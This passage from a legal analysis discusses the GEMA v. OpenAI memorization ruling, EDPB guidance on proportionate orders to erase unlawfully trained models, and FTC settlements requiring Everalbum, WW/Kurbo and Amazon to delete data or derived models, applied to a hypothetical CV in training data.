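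The court granted an injunction, ordered disclosure and left damages for later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a legal commentary that finds parts of the court's reasoning unconvincing. The ruling isn't final. The law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The appeal could set a precedent on whether memorization counts as reproduction, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*. The Munich court also mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice is expected to clarify some of the same questions, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

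The ruling would help the applicant only indirectly. A simple prompt would probably not retrieve a CV that appears only once in a fine-tuning set. Copyright also protects wording, not facts such as a phone number or a period of medical leave. Because the court relied on retrieval through prompts, its reasoning would be hard to apply to a classifier that returns only a category.

### Orders to delete a model

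When a company has unlawfully trained a model on personal data, the measures EU authorities can take include fining the company, temporarily limiting its processing, and ordering it to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset, or the model itself, according to a 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The measure has to be proportionate, so authorities may consider the harm, the amount of data, the cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

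On that basis, an order to retrain a small classifier without the applicant's CV seems easy to justify. An order to destroy a large assistant because of one CV would almost certainly be disproportionate, but such an order might be proportionate if the developer had unlawfully used millions of chats. If a developer can demonstrate that a model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, even if the training was unlawful. Authorities could still penalize the developer for the training.

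US regulators have made companies delete models. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the photo storage app Everalbum promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. In 2021, the FTC required the company to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The companies had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

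The case closest to conversation monitoring involved Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely, using them to improve its speech recognition, and failing to fully honour parents' deletion requests. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement barred it from creating or improving data products with voice data that people had asked it to delete. This restriction was aimed more at future training than at models already built.

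These cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on whether the weights contained anyone's data. The FTC didn't need to show that they did, because deleting the models stopped the companies from profiting from data they shouldn't have collected or kept. That approach could apply to a classifier as easily as to an assistant, even if neither had memorized anything, but only if the company had broken the law or a promise. Anthropic tells users that it trains on flagged chats, so a comparable case would need a violation such as training on text kept past the stated two-year limit.

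The Everalbum and WW orders covered models that the companies had built even partly from the data. In the timeline above, that would clearly include the classifier and the first assistant. It is unclear whether that would also include the successor, which learned only from the first assistant's replies.
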